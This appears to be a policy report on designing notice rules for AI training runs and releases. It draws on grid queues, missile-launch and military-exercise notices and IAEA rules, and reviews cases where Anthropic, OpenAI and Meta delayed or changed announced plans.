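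Texas Senate Bill 6, in force since June 2025, gave the commission power to set standards for any customer that wants 75 MW or more (Balch & Bingham, 2025). The law also requires a developer to disclose whether it is pursuing a similar request that might lead it to change, delay or drop this one. The developer can still file several requests, but planners can give them less weight. This rule seems sensible, since a company can have good reasons for keeping its options open.

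The commission has had more trouble deciding what to charge. An early draft of its rules required $50,000 per MW and fully refunded the remaining security only after a customer had run at its contracted demand for five years, according to a summary on Mondaq. The commission reduced the nonrefundable part in June 2026, according to *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers* (Webb, 2026). On the same day it approved "Batch Zero", the first group of large customers that ERCOT will study together. Developers were eager to join because this group will share the capacity the grid already has, while later groups may wait years for new lines.

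To enter the Batch Zero study, a developer had to show that it controlled a site, post financial security and sign a notarised statement, according to Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026). In August, on the governor's orders, ERCOT paused the process to check these statements. It will remove any project whose statement was materially false or whose developer does not respond, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*.

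In September, ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects (66.4 GW) in its top category and 158 (127.9 GW) in a second one that it will study. It left out 373 projects (302.2 GW), about 61 per cent of the demand it sorted. Some of these may be duplicates or bluffs, but others are probably real projects at an early stage, and they can apply to a later batch. By late November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its pause, so the checks have also delayed honest developers by months.

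Most developers answered ERCOT's questions, but few were willing to make their answers public. By early December, 95 per cent of the projects in the audit had responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). When ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual responses, only six were open to it. Some were worried about revealing their exact locations, and ERCOT has since offered to publish only the county. A project that ignored the audit could lose its chance of a connection, while publication was optional.

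Applications for electricity may be a poor guide to future AI training. Most of the data centres in the Texas queue may never open, and an application does not show whether the chips would train models or serve customers.

### What a training notice reserves

A notice of a training run does not reserve anything comparable to an orbit or a power line. If a developer tells the European Commission that it will train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and then drops the plan, no other developer loses its place or has to pay more. The main justification for FERC's penalties, that withdrawals impose costs on others in the queue, therefore does not apply. A regulator that copied the 20 per cent charge would mostly be punishing a change of plan. The Commission also has little reason to cancel notices as strictly as the ITU cancels filings, although it would help if old notices lapsed unless developers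 renewed them.

The analogy is much closer if a notice reserves a regulator's testing time. Suppose an agency has the staff to test four models a quarter and tests them in order of filing. It receives eight notices, and four of the first five are empty. At most one of the first four places then goes to a real model, and three or more real models have to wait. If the law lets developers release models without approval, as Senator Warner's bill would, they will not wait, and the public will get models that nobody in government has tested. Empty notices then harm the public more than the next developer in line.

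Such an agency could avoid much of the problem by borrowing the "first-ready, first-served" principle behind FERC's Order 2023. It could accept early notices from everyone but assign testers only when a developer shows that it has committed chips to the run or has a model to test. An early notice would then reserve nothing, so developers would have little reason to file an empty one to get ahead of a rival.

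FERC's exemption for power developers whose costs rise sharply also suggests how to treat an AI developer's safety stop, since in both cases the developer withdraws because of something it learned after filing. But the grid company's engineers calculate the cost increase, so a power developer cannot invent one. An AI developer's safety problem usually appears first in its own tests, so an agency that waived a charge for every reported danger would need to see the test results.

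## Evidence from military and nuclear notices between states

A government announces a missile test so that other governments will not mistake it for an attack. The notice does not reserve anything or give the government priority over others. Governments also notify one another of large military exercises and new nuclear plants. No court fines them for a false or missing notice, so these systems depend on what each side gains from them and what it can see for itself.

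### Missile launches

Satellites and radars can follow a missile from launch to impact, but operators may struggle to tell a test from a civilian rocket or an attack, as Maitre explains in *The HCoC and Strategic Risk Reduction* (2023). On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine. Russian forces went on alert and officers readied President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch, but the Russian foreign ministry had not passed the notice on.

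The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange launch notices in May 1988. The agreement's six short articles, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1988), require each side to tell the other the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each side can still withhold some detail, since it decides how large an impact area to declare and, for a launch from a submarine, need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean as the launch area.

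A launch notice is valid for four days from the launch date it gives. If Russia announces a launch for 10 March and bad weather delays it to 12 March, Russia need not send another notice, but a delay to 20 March requires a new one. Russia need not report a cancellation. American officers who see no missile cannot tell whether an engine failed or Russia never meant to launch, but this hardly matters once the notice has expired. A notification under the European AI Act, by contrast, has no expiry date.

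In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a study of these agreements, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) found no reported disruption of the 1988 agreement. Russia says it kept sending notices after February 2023, when it stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Neither side has accused the other of breaching the 1988 agreement since New START expired in February 2026. But most of the compliance record is confidential, so the evidence is largely the absence of complaints.

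In 2000 the two governments planned a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data, and a wider notice system that included space rockets. Each side would have reported a launch within 48 hours after it happened, which would have revealed any notices not followed by a launch. Disputes over missile defence, funding, liability and tax stopped the plan.

The Hague Code of Conduct extended launch notices to many more countries. Ninety-three states joined in 2002, and it now has 145 members. Under the text in SIPRI's *The International Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2002), members should announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets and give details such as the type, planned window, launch area and direction. The text sets no minimum warning time and no rule on cancellation. Members also report each year how many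 missiles and rockets they launched.

Compliance with the Code has been patchy. Russia began sending notices in 2004 but stopped in 2008, partly because the United States was not sending any. The United States began in June 2010. According to Maitre, some members ignore missiles with a range below 500 km. Brockmann and Héau write in *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* that the Code has no verification mechanism and that the rate at which members submit notices is not public. They also note that the system kept working after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

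| Agreement | Minimum warning | How long a notice lasts | If the plan changes | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, 1988 | 24 hours | Four days | No message due for a short delay or a cancellation | No reported disruption |
| US–Russian memorandum, December 2000 | 24 hours | Four-day window | Sender can extend the window at one hour's notice | Never implemented |
| Hague Code, 2002 | None | Window that the sender chooses | No rule | Patchy |
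| India–Pakistan, 2005 | 72 hours | Five-day window | Launch can take place at any time in the window | Each side complains of missing notices |

China has not joined the Code and has no launch-notice agreement with the United States. In July 2026 it tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific after warning several countries. American officials complained that their notice came only a few hours ahead and lacked detail, according to nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). The following month, 41 governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches, in a statement published by Finland's Foreign Ministry (2026). China replied that its earlier notices had been voluntary and did not bind it. An AI developer that shares its plans voluntarily could make the same argument if it stopped sharing them.

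### Why empty launch notices seem rare

Nobody seems to have published a count of launch notices that were not followed by a launch. Governments publicly complain about late, vague or missing notices, but hardly ever about invented ones. The most likely reason is that a sender would gain very little from inventing a notice.

Missile notices mostly pass Aumann's test, under which a message is not credible if an insincere sender would also want the listener to believe it. A government that plans a test launch wants its rival to believe the notice, because mistaking the launch for an attack could start a nuclear war. A government with no launch planned has little to gain from a false notice, which would make its rival take the next one less seriously and could be dangerous during a real launch.

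The exception is a government that plans an attack and calls it a test. This lie is hard to sustain because satellite and radar operators can soon see whether the missile is heading for the declared impact area. An attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces would also need far more missiles than an ordinary test. Alberque and colleagues criticise the agreement between India and Pakistan for letting a state launch several missiles in the same window, because its neighbour might fear that the tests were cover for a surprise attack.

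Satellites detect unannounced launches, so a rival can also learn something from a missing notice. Suppose a country tests 20 missiles a year and announces 19 of them, and its rival thinks the chance of an attack in any year is one in 1,000. The odds that an unannounced launch is a test rather than an attack are then about 1,000 to 1. If the country announced only ten of its tests, the odds would be about 10,000 to 1. A country that nearly always gives notice therefore causes more alarm when it fails to, which is a good reason for it to be consistent.

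Notice rules have to cover the dangerous launches. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace. India and Pakistan's 2005 agreement on notice of missile tests does not cover cruise missiles, and India took 48 hours to acknowledge the accident.

### Exercises split up or called at short notice

Notices of military exercises in Europe have a much worse record than notices about missiles, even though satellites can detect both tanks and missiles. The Vienna Document is a set of political commitments among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It requires 42 days' notice of a land exercise under a single operational command if the exercise involves at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces, according to Anthony's *Confidence- and security-building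 measures in Europe*. Above 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, the host must also invite observers.

Russia has often announced exercises at sizes just small enough to avoid observers. A 2017 NATO article compares the official figures for Russia's main annual exercises with outside estimates, though NATO is not a neutral party. According to the article, the Vienna Document does not apply to Russia's Central and Eastern districts.

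| Exercise | Military district | Troops announced | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavkaz 2008 | North Caucasus, now Southern | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Zapad 2009 | Western | 11,900 | 13,000 |
| Kavkaz 2012 | Southern | 8,000 | None |
| Zapad 2013 | Western | 11,920 | 90,000 |
| Kavkaz 2016 | Southern | 12,500 | 120,000 |
| Zapad 2017 | Western | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 |
| Vostok 2010 | Eastern | 20,000 | None |
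| Tsentr 2011 | Central | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Vostok 2014 | Eastern | 100,000 | 155,000 |
| Tsentr 2015 | Central | 95,000 | 100,000–160,000 |

The estimates are uncertain. For Kavkaz 2016, RUSI's *Zapad-2017* (2017) gives 222,000, which it attributes to the Russians. For Zapad 2017, the US Army's commander in Europe guessed more than 40,000, according to infotel.ca (2017), but the Arms Control Association reports that Western governments later conceded the official figure was probably closer to the truth. The announced figures are suspicious even without the estimates. All six for the Western and Southern districts were below 13,000, and four were between 11,900 and 12,700. Three of the four exercises elsewhere were far larger.

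A state can keep its reported troop numbers low by dividing an exercise. In 2009 Russia declared a single set of manoeuvres as three separate exercises, according to RUSI. For Zapad 2017, Russia counted 10,200 troops in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia, and gave no notice of its own because so few were exercising on its territory. Satellite images can show how many tanks are on a training ground, but not whether three exercises belong to one plan.

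A training run has the same weakness, because chips belong to the same run only if they are working on the same model. Suppose a developer trains three specialised models with 4 × 10^24 operations each and then combines them. A regulator that counted each run separately would find three runs below the European threshold of 10^25. If it added up all the computation that went into the final product, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25. It could also inspect some of the declared runs if many clustered just under the limit.

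The Vienna Document also has an exception for snap exercises, which commanders call without warning the troops. The host does not have to give notice until the troops begin the exercise. NATO counted 24 large Russian snap exercises between 2013 and November 2017. According to War on the Rocks, the Document allows them, but its drafters never meant states to use the exception routinely to avoid observers. In February 2014 a snap exercise of 150,000 troops near Ukraine helped hide the movement of Russian forces into Crimea.

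The exception depends on what the troops knew, not on what their commanders had planned. An AI rule that excused urgent training runs would have a similar loophole, since executives could prepare a run for months and tell their engineers the day it starts. The date the company reserved the chips would be harder to manipulate.

States have also been slow to update the thresholds. According to the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, they last changed the troop and weapon limits in 1992, and European armies have shrunk since. An army can now do more below the limit than the drafters expected, just as better algorithms let a developer build a stronger model below a compute threshold.

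### When a plan becomes a decision

States that have promised not to build nuclear weapons must give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the design of any new nuclear facility, so that its inspectors can prepare. Under the original Code 3.1, a clause in the detailed arrangements between the IAEA and each state, this information was normally due 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. A state could build almost an entire plant before telling the IAEA. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA's board changed the clause in 1992. Under modified Code 3.1, a state must send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build the facility or authorises construction, whichever comes first.

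Iran accepted the modified version in 2003. In March 2007, after the United Nations Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran announced that it was suspending the change and returning to the 180-day rule. The IAEA replied that a state could not do this alone.

In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant under construction inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Under the old rule, the notice was early, because no nuclear material was due at the plant for more than a year. Iran said it had chosen the site for enrichment in the second half of 2007, a few months after the suspension. The IAEA had information from other sources alleging that design work began in 2006, and satellite images showed construction at the site before 2007. Iran said the tunnels had been part of a general programme of protected sites and became an enrichment plant later.

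The IAEA's other sources, if correct, mean that Iran was probably planning the plant while it still accepted the modified rule. Iran said it made the decision after suspending the rule, in which case the dispute was about whether the suspension was valid. The images could show when the tunnels were dug but not what they were for. In 2010 the Security Council affirmed that Iran could not suspend the modified rule unilaterally. Iran agreed to apply it again under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped again in 2021.

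The phrase "becomes known" in the European AI Act leaves a similar ambiguity. A company that wanted more time could describe months of preparation as exploratory and date the decision to the day its board approved the run. Requiring notice when a company commits chips, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would avoid much of this dispute, because a regulator can check when chips were reserved but not when executives decided.

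### Notice of training runs between governments

No agreement yet requires governments to tell one another about AI training runs, but several proposals would move toward such a requirement. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing called for every country to register large training runs domestically. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international agency to monitor national regulators, and countries without a certified regulator could not import advanced chips. This would give governments a practical reason to make sure their companies' notices are accurate.

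*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold, and post-training above 10^23. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 before starting them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

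The limits on chips and training support each other. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second at 40 per cent efficiency, as in the earlier example, 16 chips would pass 10^22 operations in about 18 days but need almost five years to reach 10^24. A single cluster small enough to escape monitoring could do some unreported training but could hardly carry out a banned run. Many hidden clusters working together could carry one out, so the treaty would still depend on tracking most of the world's advanced chips.

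Under this draft, a government would gain little by reporting a training run that didn't exist, since the notice would only attract inspectors. The greater risk is that a government trains a model without giving notice. Missile notices work despite this risk because satellites detect launches whether or not the launching state agrees. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions.

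Checking notices of training runs would require several weaker sources of evidence in place of the satellite. Chip makers' sales records could show roughly how many chips a country has, and imagery and electricity use could show where most of them are. Inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the buildings could then check what the chips are doing. Only this last step would confirm a particular notice, and it needs the consent of the host government, which can withdraw it, as Iran did. A treaty should therefore treat a refusal of access as a breach, so that the other side doesn't have to prove there was a secret run.

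Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states have lasted, while broad and intrusive ones have often failed. That would suggest starting AI notices with something like the 1988 agreement. Each government would announce large runs a few weeks ahead, with a size range and a start window, and the notice would lapse if the run did not begin in time. But the 1988 agreement could be modest because both sides already had satellites. An AI agreement with equally little checking would rely much more on trust. Governments could compare the notices with the models that companies later released, but this would take months and would miss models that an army did not release.

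Both sides would also probably gain less from honest notices about AI than from honest notices about missile tests. Neither Washington nor Moscow benefits if the other mistakes a test for an attack, but a government that believes it is in a race to build the most powerful AI may prefer to hide a training run or exaggerate its size to discourage its rival. China has resisted a formal launch-notice agreement with the United States because of concerns about operational security and intelligence gathering, and it would probably object to AI notices for similar reasons. A missile test is over in about half an hour, whereas a notified training run might continue for months in a building that a rival could spy on, sabotage or attack.

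## What AI developers have announced and later changed

Since 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each changed plans for a training run or a release, and some of these changes were much easier to check than others. Radar can show whether a government fired a missile after announcing a test, but when an AI developer says it has moved a training run, outsiders often have only its word for both the old date and the new one.

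### Anthropic moves a training run to January

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed the prospectus for its initial public offering (Form S-1) with the SEC. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pre-training of a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against theft of its weights and intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It warned that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

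The shares began trading on 19 November. On 30 November Amodei publicly described the delay in his essay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which he gave a second purpose for the delay, which was to improve alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). He added that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay.

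| | Prospectus, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | People deciding whether to buy shares | The public, lawmakers and rival developers |
| Length of the delay | More than a month | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Purpose | Protection against theft | Protection against theft, and better alignment |
| Presented as | A risk to revenue and competitive position | A voluntary step towards rules for all developers |

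The two accounts are consistent, but both are vague about timing. Amodei's description fits a delay of six weeks, if Anthropic had planned to start the run on 20 November and starts on 1 January, or of 13 weeks, if it had planned to start on 1 November and starts on 31 January.

Several headlines called the delay a halt or a pause in training, but the run had not begun. Stopping a run midway can waste the chip time already used, but a company can postpone a run that has not started and use the chips for something else in the meantime.

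### What a false statement would cost

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has passed judgment on the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy. Investors rely instead on the threat of lawsuits. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement was false or misleading on an important point when it took effect, and they generally don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

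They can also sue the directors and the banks that sold the shares. Both can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, so Goldman Sachs and the other banks had a reason to ask Anthropic for evidence about its training plans. Outsiders do not know whether the banks asked about the delay.

This liability puts a company, including a start-up, at more legal risk for exaggerating its progress or plans to investors than for inventing a delay or pause. Suppose a company tells investors that a run is on schedule when it is three months late. When the truth comes out, the share price will probably fall, and investors can sue for their losses. If the company instead invents a delay, investors will later learn that its next model is coming sooner than they thought, which may well raise the price. Few investors would then have a loss to sue over, although the SEC could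 still act against the false statement.

The essay also carried some legal risk, since Anthropic had been a listed company for 11 days when Amodei published it. An SEC rule prohibits misleading statements in connection with share trading, whatever the medium. In 2018 the SEC sued Elon Musk over a Twitter post about taking Tesla private, and Musk and Tesla paid $20 million each to settle. Suing under this rule is harder than suing over a prospectus, because investors must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. American law also protects many predictions by listed companies if they come with suitable warnings, but not those made in an initial public offering. Anthropic could therefore say "we expect to start in January" more safely on 30 November than in its prospectus.

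### The missing first date

Tech Trenches, a blog by a persistent critic of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough for pre-training to begin. The author accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because a false prospectus is legally risky, but objects that the company controls both dates.

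One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pre-training some models and be moving its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. The "delay" would then be an ordinary gap between two generations of models. This is hard to rule out because outsiders don't know whether the chips, data and software would have been ready in November.

A notice rule might not have settled the matter either. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers give notice when they commit chips to a run. Anthropic had decided on the delay by 26 October. If it had planned to start in the second half of November, it had probably not yet committed chips when it made that decision, so a regulator following this advice would not have been told of the November date.

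Another reader replied that someone inside would expose the company if it were using the announcement as cover to race ahead. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and many of them must have known when the next run was due, which makes an outright invention unlikely. Employees would be less likely to catch an exaggeration. If a run was going to slip by a month for technical reasons, the company could announce a six-week delay, and few employees would know the difference.

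The better reply to the critics is that Anthropic also gave something up. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models) teams. It was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. That is only about 2 per cent of its workforce, but many of these people would otherwise have been building the next model. The company also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

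Some of this spending would have been worthwhile even for a company with no interest in safety. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of around $1 trillion, and its model weights are among its most valuable assets, so it had a commercial reason to protect them from theft. The transfer of staff to alignment work is therefore better evidence of sincerity than the transfer to security.

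Amodei emphasised the lost lead, writing that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay used up about half of that lead. The net loss may be smaller, because OpenAI also slowed down in the autumn after safety problems. Even so, Anthropic depends heavily on new products, with models less than six months old bringing in more than 80 per cent of its revenue in the last quarter covered by the prospectus, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

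Investors did not appear to treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the essay came out. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds also had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes. Anthropic had disclosed the delay five weeks earlier, so it was not news to investors.

On this evidence, Anthropic probably postponed a planned run and lost something by doing so, but it is unclear how much of the delay was for safety. A dated plan given to someone outside the company before October would have answered more of the critics' doubts than any detail in the essay.

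### Releases held back

A delay in releasing an announced model is easier to verify than a delay in training, because anyone can see that the model is not on sale. The company's reason for withholding it can still be hard to establish.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is the clearest recent case of a developer changing its release plans. The October release date seems to have become widely known only when newspapers reported that OpenAI had dropped it, so few outsiders had relied on it. OpenAI said the model had fallen short in the company's own alignment tests. This explanation is fairly believable because a company looking for an excuse would probably have avoided such an embarrassing admission. Customers never received the model, so they could not repeat the tests. Federal testers may have had access to it under Executive Order 14409, but nobody would have had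 to disclose that.

The cancellation cost OpenAI some weeks of sales of a better model, though it kept selling the earlier Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic described its Mythos model in April 2026 as too dangerous for the public, and an unauthorised group gained access to it the same day. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held the model back from February to June, and estimated that it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

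Outsiders could confirm from April on that Mythos was not generally available, but for the two months before that they have only Amodei's account. The four-month delay was nearly three times as long as the six-week training delay, yet Anthropic described what the longer delay meant giving up in a short post months afterwards and discussed the shorter one in a long essay with proposals for legislation. The prominence of an announcement is therefore a poor guide to how much the company gave up.

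In March 2025 OpenAI said it would release a language model with downloadable weights in the coming months. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release until later in the summer, citing an unexpected research result. In July he postponed it again for further safety tests and gave no new date. He pointed out that the company could not take the weights back once people had them. OpenAI released two such models on 5 August, 25 days after the second postponement, along with research in which its staff had tried to make the larger one dangerous.

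Outsiders heard the plan, followed both changes and could examine the result, so they can be fairly confident the notice was sincere. They still cannot tell whether the safety tests needed all 25 days.

In April 2025 Meta introduced a family of models called Llama 4 and previewed the largest, Behemoth, which was still training. It published test scores on which Behemoth compared favourably with rivals' models. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. Meta has not released Behemoth and has since moved on to other models.

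Meta's announcement of Behemoth was probably not a bluff, because Meta had already used a great deal of computation on the model. But the preview let Meta benefit from the test scores without releasing the model to customers. Meta had promised no firm date, so it broke no promise that anyone could hold it to. A rule requiring a date would have made it easier to count Behemoth as a missed release, but not to judge why Meta missed it.

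### A written promise that outsiders could compare

Companies also revise promises about safety procedures. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and requires stronger safeguards at each level. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not met the original promise.

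Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that Anthropic had originally also promised detailed tests to warn that a model was approaching the threshold, and that the current policy lacked them.

In this dispute, unlike the one over the November date, both sides could cite the same documents. Anthropic had kept its earlier versions online, along with a file marking the changes, so readers could judge whether the new promise was weaker. Its summary of revisions, however, did not highlight this change. The company seems to have suffered little from the change beyond some bad publicity, so a public record makes a broken promise visible but does not necessarily bring serious consequences.

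A later promise is harder to check against its wording. Anthropic, and then OpenAI, promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. In the newsletter commentary *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi concludes that both companies have given evaluators some access, but less than they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Employees do not all see the same files, so a company has room to decide what "employee-like" access means.

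### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on companies to improve their models' abilities more slowly. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and a Chinese state newspaper described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

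Support of this kind commits a company to nothing until others act. Anthropic had promised in June to slow down only if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept". Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives much the same reading of the October prospectus, in which Anthropic would accept evaluators on its own but would pace its research only along with the rest of the industry.

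Suppose three developers each promise to pause if the other two pause. They all keep their promises whether all of them pause or none does, because if none pauses, the condition is never met. To move from none pausing to all pausing, they would need a common starting date and some way for each to see that the others had stopped.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone with the example of a company that thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if the company develops it quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. The argument is coherent, but it would persuade any developer that trusts itself more than its rivals, and most probably do.

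Amodei has also promised that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. The promise does not depend on a rival acting first, but outsiders could never show that Anthropic had broken it, because only the company's leaders know what they believe.

The November essay contains a promise that is easier to test, because it sets a fixed period and does not depend on rivals. Lotz reported that after training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of every leading developer. Alignment and security research are exempt, so the company would still have to decide which work counts as safety and which as capability. Tech Trenches notes that the essay does not mention a published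 log or anyone assigned to check the 14 days.

OpenAI published perplexity measurements for a series of its models, including a newer internal one, a step that may help rivals judge one another's progress. Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text it has not seen before. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. The score does not reflect gains from post-training, and different companies' figures are hard to compare because the companies test on different data.

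### The White House accord

The most formal collective promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a one-page document that President Trump signed with the heads or senior leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models with internal controls, empower an internal team to check that the controls work, and bring in an independent auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of each company's board oversees this work.

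The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. The closest the text comes to a threat is leaving open whether the government might later turn its terms into law. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both comply while checking very different things.

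On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set some dates. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper carrying a Reuters report, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026 each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models' alignment.
- By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its internal controls.
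- By the same day it "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check. On 1 January anyone will be able to see which companies have announced a monitoring process. Only the company can confirm whether a board committee has met, and the accord commits companies only to try to do this. The White House statement mentioned no consequence for missing a date. A company that missed one would face awkward questions from officials who may be drafting new laws, and possibly from customers.

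None of the accord's four layers requires a company to give notice of a training run or release, or to carry out a plan it has announced, so a company could meet every milestone and still announce a made-up date for its next model.

### What these cases leave out

Eight cases from three companies and one accord are too few for percentages, and several rest mainly on the companies' own accounts. When developers gave reasons for a delay, they mostly cited safety. Newspapers suggested that Behemoth and, in 2024, Claude 3.5 Opus had disappointed their makers. Companies have an obvious reason to mention safety and keep quiet about disappointing results.

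The largest gap in the evidence is the plans that developers never made public. If a developer plans four runs, announces one and drops two of the others, there is no public record of the two it dropped. Economists could compare carmakers' plans with their output because a trade journal printed the plans in advance, but nobody outside the AI companies has a list of the training runs they intended to start. The public cases therefore cannot show how often developers abandon runs, or how many of the abandoned runs they seriously intended to carry out.

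| Case | Did outsiders know the plan first? | What changed, and the reason given | Cost to the developer | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's next model, 2026 | No | Pre-training moved from November to January, for security and alignment | Staff moved; at least six weeks of lead | Only people with access to internal schedules |
| Anthropic's Mythos, 2026 | Not before April | Held back from February to June as too dangerous | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | Anyone from April; only Anthropic before that |
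| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Apparently not | October release shelved after alignment tests | Some weeks of sales; embarrassing results | Anyone for the missing release; OpenAI for the tests |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Yes | Postponed twice, for research and then for safety tests | Weeks of delay | Anyone, once the weights were public |
| Meta's Behemoth, 2025 | Yes, without a firm date | Not released; reportedly too little improvement | Training cost and some reputation | Anyone for the missing release; Meta for the reason |
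| Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 | Yes | Replaced by a different standard in a later policy | Bad publicity | Anyone, by comparing versions |
| Pledges to slow down if rivals do | Yes | Nothing, since the condition has not been met | None so far | Nobody without sight of every rival's work |
| White House accord, 2026 | Yes | Dates added on 3 December | Staff and auditors; no stated penalty | The public for announcements; auditors and boards for the rest |

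## How an AI notice rule could make empty notices costly

Critics could not tell whether Anthropic's postponed training run ever had a November start date, because nobody outside the company held a dated copy of the plan. A notice rule could put such a copy on file and make it costly to file a plan that was never serious. Lawmakers can choose from at least eight devices, most of them already used for takeovers, layoffs, satellites or power grids. They need to address five problems: empty notices, runs or releases without notice, dates that keep slipping, pauses that nobody can confirm, and safety withdrawals that a poorly designed rule would punish.

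| Device | For a training run | For a release | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice tied to committed resources | Due when the developer commits chips | Due when a model exists to hand over | Empty notices, slipping dates |
| Evidence filed with the notice | Chip records, small-scale experiments, compute estimate | Test results and access to the model | Empty notices |
| Expiry date and duty to update | Lapses if the run does not start in its window | Lapses if the release is well past its date | Slipping dates |
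| Ban on blanket notices | One notice per run, with a narrow size range | One notice per model | Empty notices |
| Signature by a liable officer | Officer certifies the chips and the list of runs | Officer certifies the test record | Empty notices, some missing ones |
| Fee or deposit | Paid on filing, scaled to the run | Paid on filing, to fund testing | Empty notices |
| Minimum wait | Between notice and start | Between access and release | Releases without notice |
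| Lock-out after withdrawal | No new notice for some months | No new date for some months | Empty notices, slipping dates |

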